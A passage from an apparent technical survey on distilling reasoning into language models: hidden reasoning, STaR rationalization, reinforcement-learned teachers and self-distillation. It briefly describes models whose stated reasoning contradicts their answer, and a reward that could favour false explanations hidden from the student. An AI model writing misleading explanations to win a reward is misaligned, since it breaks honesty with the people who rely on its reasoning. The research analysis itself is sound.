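Some problems are too hard to learn without writing out the steps at first. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) trained models on full traces and then gradually removed the steps. For 12 × 34, the full trace gives the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. Training deletes tokens from the front of the trace, so the model soon has to write 360 without first writing 48, and eventually has to give 408 directly. Each stage requires slightly more hidden computation than the one before. On seven-digit multiplication, deleting 8 tokens per pass through the data worked better than deleting 16, and deleting from the front of the trace worked better than deleting from the end.

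An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a second network to predict, from the question alone, the internal states of a teacher that wrote out its steps. The student used these predictions to answer. With OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), this method solved 97% of four-digit multiplications and 10% of five-digit ones, while gradual removal solved 100% and 95%.

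The table gives some of the accuracies Deng and colleagues report. The last column shows how much of the gain from written steps remained once the student stopped writing them.

| Student and task | Answers only | Steps removed during training | Steps written at test | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, nine-digit multiplication | 0% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
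| GPT-2 Medium, GSM8K | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |

The length of a trace does not reliably predict whether a student can do without it. Traces for nine-digit multiplication had 246 tokens and those for GSM8K typically about 20, yet the student could drop the multiplication steps with almost no loss of accuracy. One likely reason is that long multiplication applies the same procedure to every pair of numbers, while each word problem needs its own sequence of operations. The multiplication students also had 808,000 error-free examples generated by a program.

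In other methods, the student still does extra computation before it answers, but in several hidden steps instead of text. One of these methods, Coconut, trains the student only on the final answer. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a target for each hidden step and reports that this makes training more stable, so intermediate supervision can be useful even when the steps are not text.

### What the student learns in place of the steps

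A student that has stopped writing its steps might still carry them out in sequence internally, or it might have found a shortcut. *Learning through Internalization* studied this with small transformers that had to add as many as 25 numbers on a clock face and give the final position. As in He and colleagues' clock experiment, the students learned from intermediate positions but not from final positions alone. After the intermediate positions were gradually removed, many students still gave the right answer immediately. Even a single layer was sometimes enough, and at a fixed total size, wider networks succeeded more often than deeper ones. A network that carried out 25 additions in sequence would need about 25 layers, so these students had probably found a way to combine the numbers in parallel.

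The shortcuts were less reliable than written steps. When the test numbers came from a distribution that favored certain totals, students that wrote their steps did about as well as before, but far fewer of the students that had stopped writing them reached 95% accuracy. In the runs that the paper shows in detail, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs fell further as more steps were removed from training. The paper also cites Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that such hidden reasoning can overfit to specific patterns.

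Students were less likely to stop writing out their steps on clocks with 11 or 13 positions than on clocks with 14, 15 or 16. The paper proves that a network can handle some clocks compactly by splitting them. For example, it can find a position on a 12-hour clock by tracking the total on a 3-hour clock and a 4-hour clock. Clocks with 11 or 13 positions can't be split this way because those numbers are prime. This explains at most part of the difference, because a clock with 16 positions can't be split this way either, yet it was easier than those with 11 or 13.

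For parity, two papers prove that removing the written steps can work. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the same tournament of pairs as Wies and colleagues and removes one whole round of steps at a time, while each layer of the network takes over one round. For 16 secret bits, this takes four stages and four layers. *Learning through Internalization* proves a similar result for a single layer that ends up correct on every possible input. In both proofs, the network's design makes the task much easier. The single layer has a built-in component that turns a sum into odd or even, so it only has to learn which positions to add. Huang and colleagues restrict each layer's attention to match the rounds of the tournament.

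Huang and colleagues' student also keeps some of its room to compute, because blank positions replace the deleted steps and the network uses them for hidden intermediate results. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which models solved complex reasoning tasks while writing only dots, which suggests that extra positions can sometimes matter more than the text in them. But Qwen3-32B depended on the content of its steps in He and colleagues' filler test.

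### Which problems keep needing the steps

Training a student on a teacher's traces does not by itself teach it to answer without writing out steps, and may make this harder. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to its eventual answer on four-option medical questions before it wrote any steps. This probability fell from 0.75 before training on traces to 0.64 afterwards, so the trained model's answer was less settled when it began writing. A student that must answer directly needs training on direct answers, either alongside the explanations or as the steps are removed.

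A student can learn to solve problems without writing out the steps, even when its teacher needs to write them out. This has worked best where one procedure covers every problem, the procedure has a shortcut that can be computed in parallel, and the test resembles the training data. Written steps remain useful for varied word problems and unfamiliar inputs. They are also hard to avoid when each result depends on the one before and no shortcut exists, because a network that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute the answer.

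A student can also write out only some of the steps. On eleven-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small was over 70% accurate with some steps removed, and four times as fast as with the full trace. With all the steps removed, it got nothing right. *Learning through Internalization* also trained students on a mixture of full, shortened and missing traces, with a hint about how long the output should be. The same student could then answer immediately or write out every step.

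Larger models may have more shortcuts available than their direct answers suggest. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) changed the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, after a prompt that asked for a direct answer. For each question, they searched for a direction of change that led to the right answer after a short piece of text. Mean accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary written steps, which used about ten times as many tokens. But each question had its own direction, so the result shows that a short route to the answer often exists, not that the model could find it unaided. Mehrafarin and Konstas leave training models to find these routes to future work.

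## Teachers who are given the answer and explain it

A teacher that keeps failing at a problem may still be able to explain a solution once somebody shows it one. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Let $x$ be the problem, $y$ the correct answer and $r$ a piece of reasoning that the teacher might write. Then

$$p(r\mid x,y)=p(r\mid x)\,\frac{p(y\mid x,r)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the teacher reaches the right answer in 1 attempt out of 100, so $p(y\mid x)=0.01$. Reasoning that reliably leads to the answer becomes 100 times as likely once the teacher takes the answer into account. A sound explanation that the teacher would have written in 6 out of 1,000 attempts now appears in 6 out of 10.

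In the other four, the reasoning reaches the right answer through a mistake or a lucky guess, because the formula raises the probability of such reasoning by the same factor. A teacher given the answer can also remain almost unable to explain it. If it only ever reaches the answer by guessing, and would write a sound explanation once in a billion attempts without the answer, having the answer raises that only to one in ten million. Real models only approximate this calculation. A model with the answer in its prompt may ignore it, or write something unrelated and repeat the answer at the end.

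### Showing the answer after a failed attempt

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method of this kind in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, as both teacher and student. They had a large set of problems with answers, but only a handful of worked examples for the prompt.

The model first attempts every training problem, writing its reasoning and then an answer, and the researchers keep the attempts that end in the correct answer. For each problem the model got wrong, they add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write its reasoning again. They call this second pass rationalization. They discard any new attempt that still ends in a wrong answer. They remove the hint from the rest, so that the model appears to have reached the answer unaided, and train on the correct attempts from both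 passes. The trained model writes the next batch of reasoning, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising. Each round of training starts from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

Without the second pass, a problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to training, much like a group of failed attempts in reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues ran the method with and without rationalization on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. The last column gives the share of training problems for which only the second pass produced a usable explanation.

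| Task | Trained on answers only | STaR without rationalization | STaR with rationalization | Training problems added by rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% | 8.5% |
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% | 0.5% |

On GSM8K, knowing the final number of a word problem did little to help the model work out how to reach it. The hints let it explain about 37 more of the 7,473 training problems. More than 70% of the problems never got a usable explanation, although the model had seen all the answers. The run with rationalization solved about eight more test problems, but it also trained for ten more rounds.

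The same kind of hint worked much better for addition. After one round of training with rationalization, GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32%. It could also learn sums of several lengths at once, whereas without rationalization it generally had to become good at one length before it made progress on the next. This is probably because the answer to a sum contains most of the working. In 345 + 467 = 812, the digits 2, 1 and 8 are the results for the three columns, so the teacher only has to supply the carries. The answer to a word problem usually gives only the result of the last step, and there may be as many as eight steps.

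CommonsenseQA has a different weakness. A guess is right about 20% of the time, so a correct answer is poor evidence of good reasoning. In one question from the paper, a squirrel ran up to its home, and the model had to choose where a small dog is likely to be barking. Its explanation was "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree." This explanation passes the filter because the answer is correct. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues kept hints in part of the training data, and the model learned that the hinted option was always right. When asked where Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model argued for the airport but answered "train station", the hinted option.

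The researchers tried sampling more varied attempts to cover the unsolved problems, but this made the model worse because more of the attempts reached the right answer through bad reasoning. They also expect trouble with yes-or-no questions, where half of all guesses are correct, and leave open how to filter out bad reasoning.

### Explaining programs the teacher could not write

A complete solution shows far more of how to reach an answer than the final answer alone does. In competitive programming, thousands of correct programs are public, but written explanations of how to come up with them are scarce. In *Explaining Competitive-Level Programming Solutions using LLMs*, Li, Tworkowski and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain accepted programs from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. The people who had written the programs scored the explanations from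 −2 to 2, giving GPT-3.5 an average of 0.81 and GPT-4 an average of 1.30.

Both models were good at describing what a program did. GPT-3.5 scored near zero or below on explaining why the program was correct, and GPT-4 scored noticeably higher. In one problem, the task is to decide whether a list of numbers can be put in increasing order by swapping the signs of any two numbers that have opposite signs, as many times as needed. The list 1, −2, 3 can, because swapping the signs of the first two numbers gives −1, 2, 3. The program moves all the minus signs to the front and checks whether the list is sorted. The model described these steps correctly but missed why they are valid, which is that repeated swaps can move the minus signs anywhere.

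GPT-3.5 solved up to 42.4% of 165 contest problems within ten attempts when given a description from such an explanation as a hint, compared with 6.1% without one. Each hint described a correct solution to the problem GPT-3.5 was attempting, so this shows how much of the solution the explanation conveyed. It does not show that a student can learn from explanations and then solve new problems.

In *Distilling Algorithmic Reasoning from LLMs via Explaining Solution Programs*, Li and Mooney (2024) used GPT-4 as a teacher to explain programs it was given. Only 12% of GPT-4's own solutions to a sample of 200 training problems were correct. They gave it 8,248 problems, each with an accepted program, and had it write commentary like that published by contest organizers, covering how to approach the problem, the key idea, the steps and common mistakes. A student model then learned to write such commentary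 from the problem alone. At test time, a copy of GPT-3.5 without additional training used the student's commentary to write the program.

The test consisted of 246 problems published after GPT-3.5's training data ended. The table shows how many the system solved within ten attempts when GPT-3.5 filled both roles.

| Who plans the solution | Problems solved out of 246 |
|---|---|
| Untrained model writes the commentary | 8 |
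| Model trained on the programs alone writes the code directly | 4 |
| Model trained on explanations writes the full commentary | 12 |
| The same, but the coder sees only the step-by-step part | 15 |

The numbers are small, and Li and Mooney picked the step-by-step part because it scored best on these problems. To check whether the gain was luck, they pooled the 23 problems that either version had solved across several runs and drew 100 new commentaries for each. The trained student's commentaries led to a correct program for all 23 problems, and the untrained student's for 14. Untrained models also tended towards brute-force programs that ran too slowly to count as correct, and the trained student did this less often.

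Training on the same programs without the explanations left the model worse than no training. Li and Mooney suggest that contestants write hurried code that is hard to learn from. But the model trained on programs also stopped reasoning before it wrote code, so the comparison isn't quite even. When the researchers forbade an untrained model to reason first, it solved 5 problems instead of 8. The lost reasoning may account for much of the damage from training on programs, but it doesn't account for the gain from training on explanations.

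GPT-4's explanations of the hardest programs were probably less accurate, so Li and Mooney gave easier problems twice the weight in training. For a smaller student, this raised the score from 3.3% to 3.7%, which is one more problem solved. To keep explanations accurate, *The Imitation Game* (2026) instead adds commands to the accepted program that print intermediate values as it runs. The teacher receives the code and these values, picks the most informative values and fills in the reasoning between them, without mentioning that a program exists. This gives the teacher correct intermediate results to work towards, as well as a correct final result.

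### Rewarding explanations that a student can follow

GPT-J and GPT-4 wrote their explanations without being trained to teach. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) of Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, trained a model to teach, which they call a Reinforcement-Learned Teacher. It receives a question $x$ and a full written solution $s$, and writes an explanation $e$ that connects the two. Its training reward comes from a separate student model.

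One part of the reward is higher when the explanation makes the solution more predictable. The student reads the question and the explanation, and the researchers look up the probability it gives to each token of the solution:

$$r^{\mathrm{SS}}=\operatorname{avg}_j\,\ell_j+\alpha\min_j\,\ell_j,\qquad \ell_j=\log p_S(s_j\mid x,e,s_{<j})$$

The minimum keeps the teacher from neglecting a single difficult token in a long solution. The other part measures how far the explanation depends on having seen the solution. At each token of the explanation, it compares the teacher's probabilities for the next token with those of the student, which sees only the question and the explanation up to that point:

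$$r^{\mathrm{KL}}=\operatorname{avg}_t\,D_t+\alpha\max_t\,D_t,\qquad D_t=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,s,e_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,e_{<t})\big)$$

The teacher's reward is $r^{\mathrm{SS}}-\lambda r^{\mathrm{KL}}$, with $\lambda=3$ and $\alpha=0.01$. Explanations that are too long or ignore the required format lose a further point.

With this reward, the teacher can start from almost any level of skill. Explanations of the same solution nearly always differ in how much they help the student, so reinforcement learning can compare them from the start, whereas failed attempts all earn the same reward.

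### A toy example with invented numbers

In the keystroke problem, typing the numbers from 1 to 500 takes 1,392 keystrokes. Suppose "1,392" is a single token, and the student gives it a probability of 0.02 when it sees only the question. An explanation that counts the one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers separately raises this to 0.6, which increases the log probability from −3.91 to −0.51, a gain of about 3.4. A teacher that just writes "The answer is 1,392" raises the probability to 0.99, a log-probability gain of about 3.9, so $r^{\mathrm{SS}}$ alone gives a higher reward for copying the answer than for explaining it.

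The penalty reverses the order, ranking the explanation above the bare answer. When the teacher writes "1,392" with no working before it, it gives that token a probability near 1, while the student gives it 0.02, so the disagreement there is about 3.91. If the bare answer has five tokens and the two models agree on the other four, the average disagreement is 0.78 and the penalty is three times that, or 2.35. If the real explanation has 100 fairly predictable tokens with an average disagreement of 0.05, its penalty is only 0.15. Without the small terms with $\alpha$, the explanation scores −0.51 − 0.15 = −0.66, and the bare answer scores −0.01 − 2.35 = −2.36.

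A teacher can lower the average by writing a longer text. If the unexplained "1,392" is one of 500 tokens, it adds only about 0.02 to the penalty through the average. This is one reason for the maximum term, which adds about 0.12 for that token however long the text is.

The training results were largely what one would expect from the formulas. When Cetin and colleagues removed $r^{\mathrm{KL}}$, the teacher learned to repeat the solution as its explanation. A student trained on these texts averaged 34.1% on three sets of test problems, down from 39.2% before training. When they kept $r^{\mathrm{KL}}$ but removed the minimum and maximum terms, the teacher padded its explanations with repetitions, and the student averaged 47.4%. With the full reward, the student averaged 49.5%.

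### A small teacher against a large one

The teacher started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Cetin and colleagues first trained it briefly on existing traces from DeepSeek-R1, rearranged so that the solution came before the reasoning. They then ran reinforcement learning for 125 steps on fewer than 17,000 math and coding problems, with 64 explanations in each group. The teacher then explained each of these problems, and the researchers put the explanation between the question and the solution. Students trained on these examples, learning to write the reasoning and then the solution from the question alone.

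They compared these students with others trained on the same questions and solutions, but with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Another model had cleaned up R1's reasoning, but the small teacher's explanations were unedited. The tests were the 2024 AIME, 500 competition problems from MATH, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Student | Source of the reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
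|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | No training | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| 7B | 7B teacher | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| 32B | No training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 53.2% |
| 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| 32B | 7B teacher | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% | 73.2% |

The larger student was already well ahead of the teacher's starting model before training, and it still improved by 20 points. The small teacher's lead over R1's reasoning is much less certain. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems and each student had one try at each, so the AIME gap is a single problem for both student sizes. With only 1,000 training examples, the lead was wider, averaging 5.1 points for the 7B student and 5.8 for the 32B one. On a set of recent coding problems, the 7B student did slightly better with R1's reasoning. Sakana AI's website gives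 the 7B result as 26.3% against 18.9%, but these figures match the relative improvement over the untrained student, so they are not accuracies.

R1 also helped train the small teacher. The teacher's first training examples came from R1, and the student that supplied its rewards had trained on R1's reasoning. In the examples that Cetin and colleagues print, the solution given to the teacher matches the one in the R1 data and sets out the approach in a few paragraphs. So the teacher had more than the final answer to work from, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would do with only that answer.

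Cetin and colleagues also tested how much the reinforcement learning contributed. Before starting it, they had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem, ranked them by the reward, and trained one student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations generally did better (the correlation was above 0.89). The top-ranked explanations improved the 7B student by nearly 7 points, about 90% of the improvement from R1's reasoning. Explanations from the fully trained teacher improved it by about 10 points. A small model can therefore provide most of the improvement without reinforcement learning if it is given the solution and some training on R1's traces, and the reward is used to select its best explanations.

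The same 7B model made a much worse teacher when it was trained to solve problems instead of explaining given answers. Cetin and colleagues used reasoning from several teachers to prepare a 7B student for a further round of ordinary reinforcement learning. The student averaged 50.5% after learning from the explaining teacher and 48.3% after learning from R1. After learning from the teacher trained to solve problems, it averaged only 38.6%, or 43.9% if another model had first cleaned up the reasoning. Unlike the explaining teacher, that teacher had not been trained on R1's traces, so the type of reward explains only part of the difference.

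Cetin and colleagues also used the teacher on a new task, countdown, without retraining it. In countdown, the student has to combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For 3, 5 and 20 with a target of 75, a solution is 3 × (20 + 5). They gave the teacher 16,000 countdown problems with solutions and trained a student on its explanations. That student scored higher than the 50.8% reached by a student trained directly on countdown with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had added little, since a student trained on other math and coding problems, but no countdown problems, reached 49.2%.

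The teacher therefore seems to have learned something about explaining that carries over between tasks. But it still received the solution to every problem. A countdown solution gives the complete calculation but leaves out the search, meaning which combinations to try and when to give up on one. The teacher has to write a plausible search for a result it already knows.

Sakana AI suggests that one model might eventually be both teacher and student. Related methods already show a model the solution and have it guide its own attempts token by token.

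### When the supplied solution is wrong

Neither part of the reward checks whether $s$ is true. The reward measures how well the student can follow a text to whatever solution the researchers supplied. Suppose the answer key for the keystroke problem contains a typing error and gives 1,382. An explanation with the correct count leads the student to 1,392, so the student assigns 1,382 a probability of, say, 0.001. A false explanation could claim that there are 85 two-digit numbers instead of 90, which makes the total 1,382, and raise that answer's probability to 0.6. The log probability is then about 6.4 higher, so reinforcement learning would push the teacher towards the false explanation.

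The penalty for surprising tokens discourages false steps to some extent, because a student that has learned there are 90 two-digit numbers will give "85" a low probability. If that probability is 0.001 and the explanation has 100 tokens, the extra penalty is about 0.4, which is far too small to cancel a gain of 6.4. A larger $\lambda$ would increase the penalty, but it would also discourage true steps that the student finds unlikely, and those may be the ones it most needs to learn. If the student hasn't learned how many two-digit numbers there are, the false step may add no penalty. The teacher would therefore do best by placing its mistakes where the student can't detect them. Such explanations may or may not also persuade people.

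Models can readily explain wrong answers. Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, gave GPT-3.5 questions with random wrong answers and had it explain those answers. They used the explanations as worked examples in the prompt for new questions. On one set of medical questions, accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 56.6% when the examples explained correct answers. The corresponding figures were 59.4% and 59.6% on a second medical set, and 59.1% and 59.7% on general-knowledge questions.

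The false explanations did almost no harm, which could be used to defend the method. But the examples were only in the prompt, and a student that trains on false explanations could learn the errors. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether an explanation led a model back to the answer it was meant to support. For three models, 94% to 98% of the explanations did. Because nearly every explanation passed, this check can do little to separate true answers from false ones.

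A better defense is to check the solutions before the teacher sees them. The programs that GPT-4 explained had passed the contest website's hidden tests, and anyone can check a countdown solution by doing the arithmetic. When checking is much easier than solving, as in these tasks, a computer can sometimes find solutions by brute force and leave the teacher to explain them. If there is no answer key, Zelikman and colleagues suggest having the model attempt each problem many times and treating the most common answer as correct. This removes occasional mistakes, but if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the wrong answer would be treated as correct.

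All of these methods need a source of correct solutions. Contestants wrote the programs that GPT-4 explained, and people wrote the answers to GSM8K. Cetin and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher also depends on correct solutions and may have to get them from a larger model when none are available. That model would have to be able to solve the task.

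## A model that teaches itself with the solution in view

A teacher that has seen the solution can also help by scoring the student's own attempt instead of writing an explanation. The idea behind this predates language models and goes back to 2009, when Vapnik and Vashist set out a theory of learning with privileged information, the help that a student gets only in training. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) recounts that Vapnik and Vashist wanted this help to improve the student's learning without giving it anything to copy. In their model, the help only identifies which examples are difficult and never enters the student's final decision. In 2016, Lopez-Paz and colleagues showed that distillation is a special case of this theory, because a teacher that distills in effect passes privileged information to its student.

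In on-policy self-distillation, the informed teacher is a copy of the student. Unlike the Reinforcement-Learned Teacher, it writes nothing.

### How the model scores its own attempt

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, illustrate the method with an easy problem, the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher's prompt contains the problem, a reference solution (the derivative is $6x+2$, which gives 14) and a request to solve the problem in its own way. After this prompt comes the student's attempt, as if the teacher had written it. The teacher reads the attempt once and gives, at every position, its probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed. The loss is close to the one for on-policy distillation,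 but the teacher also sees the solution and the two models trade places in the KL:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{(x,y^\star)}\,\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\,\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y^\star,\hat y_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<n})\big)$$

where $y^\star$ is the solution and $\hat y$ is the student's attempt. At each position, a token becomes more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

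A student that copies finished traces practises continuing text that somebody else wrote, but when tested it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. In self-distillation, the student trains on its own text from the start. Self-distillation also gives every token of a failed attempt a target, whereas Zelikman and colleagues' STaR discards any attempt that ends in a wrong answer.

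### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The student made one attempt at each problem and stopped after 1,024 tokens. With GRPO, the comparison method, the student made eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Student | Before training | Copying the solutions | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, 100 steps | Self-distillation, best |
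|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

Only the smallest student improved by much. For the other two, the result at 100 steps was slightly below GRPO's best, and the "best" columns make both methods look better because they report the highest score reached during training. Copying the solutions made every student worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' concise style, which led the students to reason more briefly at test. Self-distillation saves tokens, but Robert and Qader cite a measurement in which one step on the 8B model took 20.6 seconds, against 11.2 for a step of GRPO.

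Besides a reference solution, feedback on the attempt can be useful in the teacher's prompt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used such feedback in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, including error messages from programs that crashed. In one example, the student had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and its code ended the range at `n + 1`. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the same model reread its code after this feedback, its probabilities dropped mainly at the mistake and hardly changed elsewhere.

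An 8B student reached 48.8% on recent competitive programming problems with this method, compared with 41.2% with GRPO. When the environment gave only a pass or a fail, Hübotter and colleagues showed the teacher one of the student's own successful attempts at the same problem. Accuracy averaged 70.2% across science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better on biology.

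Error messages are especially useful when the student never succeeds and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Hübotter and colleagues took programming problems that a model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, and trained the model on each problem separately. It found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. Here, the teacher had no solution, only a program that ran the code and reported what went wrong.

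In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher a demonstration of the task. After each step, they updated the teacher's parameters $\phi$ to $\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\phi$, where $\theta$ denotes the student's parameters, so the teacher's parameters slowly moved toward the student's. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that this method uses the teacher's probabilities as the complete target at every position, and proposes limiting how much the demonstration influences the target.

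### A jump the student cannot justify

The teacher's probabilities suit a reader who has seen the solution. Suppose the student is counting the keystrokes needed to type the numbers from 1 to 500. It has written that the one-digit numbers take 9 and the two-digit numbers take 180, but has not yet counted the three-digit numbers. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | Student | Informed teacher | Contribution to the KL |
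|---|---|---|---|
| "Now" (count the three-digit numbers) | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| "Wait" (check the work so far) | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| "So" (state the total) | 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.48 |

The teacher has read that the total is 1,392, so it can reasonably finish here. Training makes "So" more likely and the other two words less likely. But a student that writes "So the total is" at this point has only 9 and 180 to work with, and will probably write 189. After enough repetition it might memorize 1,392, but it would still have learned to stop counting too early, and the memorized total won't help when the question changes to the numbers from 1 to 700.

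Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher and student differed far more on a few stylistic words than on mathematical tokens, so they capped the contribution of each vocabulary item. This safeguard happens to help here. With a cap of 0.05, the term for "So" exceeds the limit and no longer affects the update, and training makes "Now" more likely instead. "Wait" still becomes less likely.

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a jump in an agent that operates simulated apps by writing code. With a privileged instruction in its prompt, the model fetched a list of recommended songs, counted how often each artist appeared and submitted the most frequent one, in two turns. A student trained to match it, and tested without the instruction, also took two turns and finished just as confidently. But it looked up playlists instead of recommendations,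 declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never assigned. In the worst case, students trained this way performed worse than the untrained model.

Su and colleagues cite a proof by Yang and colleagues that the disagreement between student and teacher cannot fall below

$$I(Y_k;\sigma\mid X,Y_{<k})$$

This is the mutual information between the teacher's next token $Y_k$ and the privileged information $\sigma$, given everything the student can see. It measures how much knowing $\sigma$ would improve a prediction of the teacher's next token. In the keystroke problem, the answer follows from the question, so a student with unlimited computing power could close the gap. But if an agent's instruction contains facts that appear nowhere in its prompt, no student can close the gap.

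Robotics researchers faced the same problem earlier. Robert and Qader take from their work the rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives at test time. In one project, a simulated car learned to drive with access to the exact layout of the scene, then taught a second car that had only a camera. This worked because the second car could recover the layout from the image.

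To fix this, Su and colleagues stop using the informed model's probabilities as a target. When most of the student's attempts at a task fail, another model uses them and a reference solution to write a short instruction. The student tries again with the instruction in its prompt, and GRPO trains on these new attempts without removing it. In 78% of the successful attempts they examined, only one turn depended heavily on the instruction. The student could have produced the other turns without it, so rewarding them also helps when the instruction is gone. Average scores were 7% to 58% higher, in relative terms, than with plain GRPO. Unlike self-distillation from a reference solution, the method needs a program that can check whether an attempt succeeded.

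### Solving a problem and finding a mistake

Self-distillation assumes that a model with the solution can judge an attempt made without it. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested this assumption on three sizes of Qwen3 in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. For each model, they collected problems it had failed in all 12 attempts, then let it try again with the problem alone, with a solution to a different problem, or with the correct solution. They also cut off 50 failed attempts per model just after the first error and had the model continue from there.

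| Model | Task | Problem only | Another problem's solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Solve hard problems | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| 4B | Solve hard problems | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| 8B | Solve hard problems | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |
| 1.7B | Recover from an error | 48.5% | 41.5% | 74.5% |
| 4B | Recover from an error | 66.0% | 51.0% | 88.5% |
| 8B | Recover from an error | 63.0% | 53.5% | 88.5% |

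The models clearly used the content of the solution, since a mismatched solution gave no comparable benefit, but they did not always understand it. On the hard problems, a third of the improved answers closely reproduced the supplied solution, and fewer than half were complete arguments on their own.

The models were much worse at recognizing errors. Qiu and Agarwal showed them partial attempts and asked whether everything so far was correct. With the solution in view, the models flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error, and the 4B and 8B models flagged fewer than they did without the solution. A model can recover from an error by following the solution to the end without noticing where the student went wrong. The scores are low partly because answers in the wrong format counted as wrong. A model could also, in principle, mark an error through its token probabilities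 even if it doesn't report the error when asked.

Qiu and Agarwal therefore also checked the probabilities. If the teacher can detect mistakes, it should disagree more with wrong attempts than with correct ones, but in most settings its disagreement separated the two little better than chance. They also had each student write four continuations from a point just before an error, and used the teacher's probabilities to pick one. This raised the 1.7B model's success rate from 57.4% to 63.1%, but the larger models showed no measurable gain. Hübotter and colleagues' teacher did find the mistake in the range function, but the feedback it received had practically identified that mistake already.

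One response is to give the teacher a correction of the student's own attempt. Robert and Qader describe experiments by Kara and Ersoy in which a separate critic model copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones in the student's style. When the prompt contained this correction, the teacher's probabilities changed only at the wrong steps, whereas a reference solution changed them at every token. Accuracy was 5.27 points higher than with the reference solution. However, the critic has to find the errors, a skill that Qiu and Agarwal's teachers lacked.

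Students may also learn corrections without applying them. In a pilot, Qiu and Agarwal had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, mark errors, then trained students on verified repairs. The students learned to predict the repairs but did not get better at recovering from errors when they wrote freely. The test had only 20 to 25 questions, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them, so there was little room to improve.

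*VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a smaller role. It shows the solution to both the teacher and a critic, a second model trained on the student's results to estimate how likely the student is to succeed from its current position without help. A token gets positive credit if the attempt turns out better than the critic estimated, and the teacher's preference can change that credit by at most 20%. Average accuracy on mathematics was 2.59 points higher for a Qwen3 student and 1.81 points higher for an OLMo 3 student than with the same kind of reinforcement learning using an ordinary critic and no teacher. Self-distillation alone lowered both students' scores.

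### How much of the gain comes from the solution

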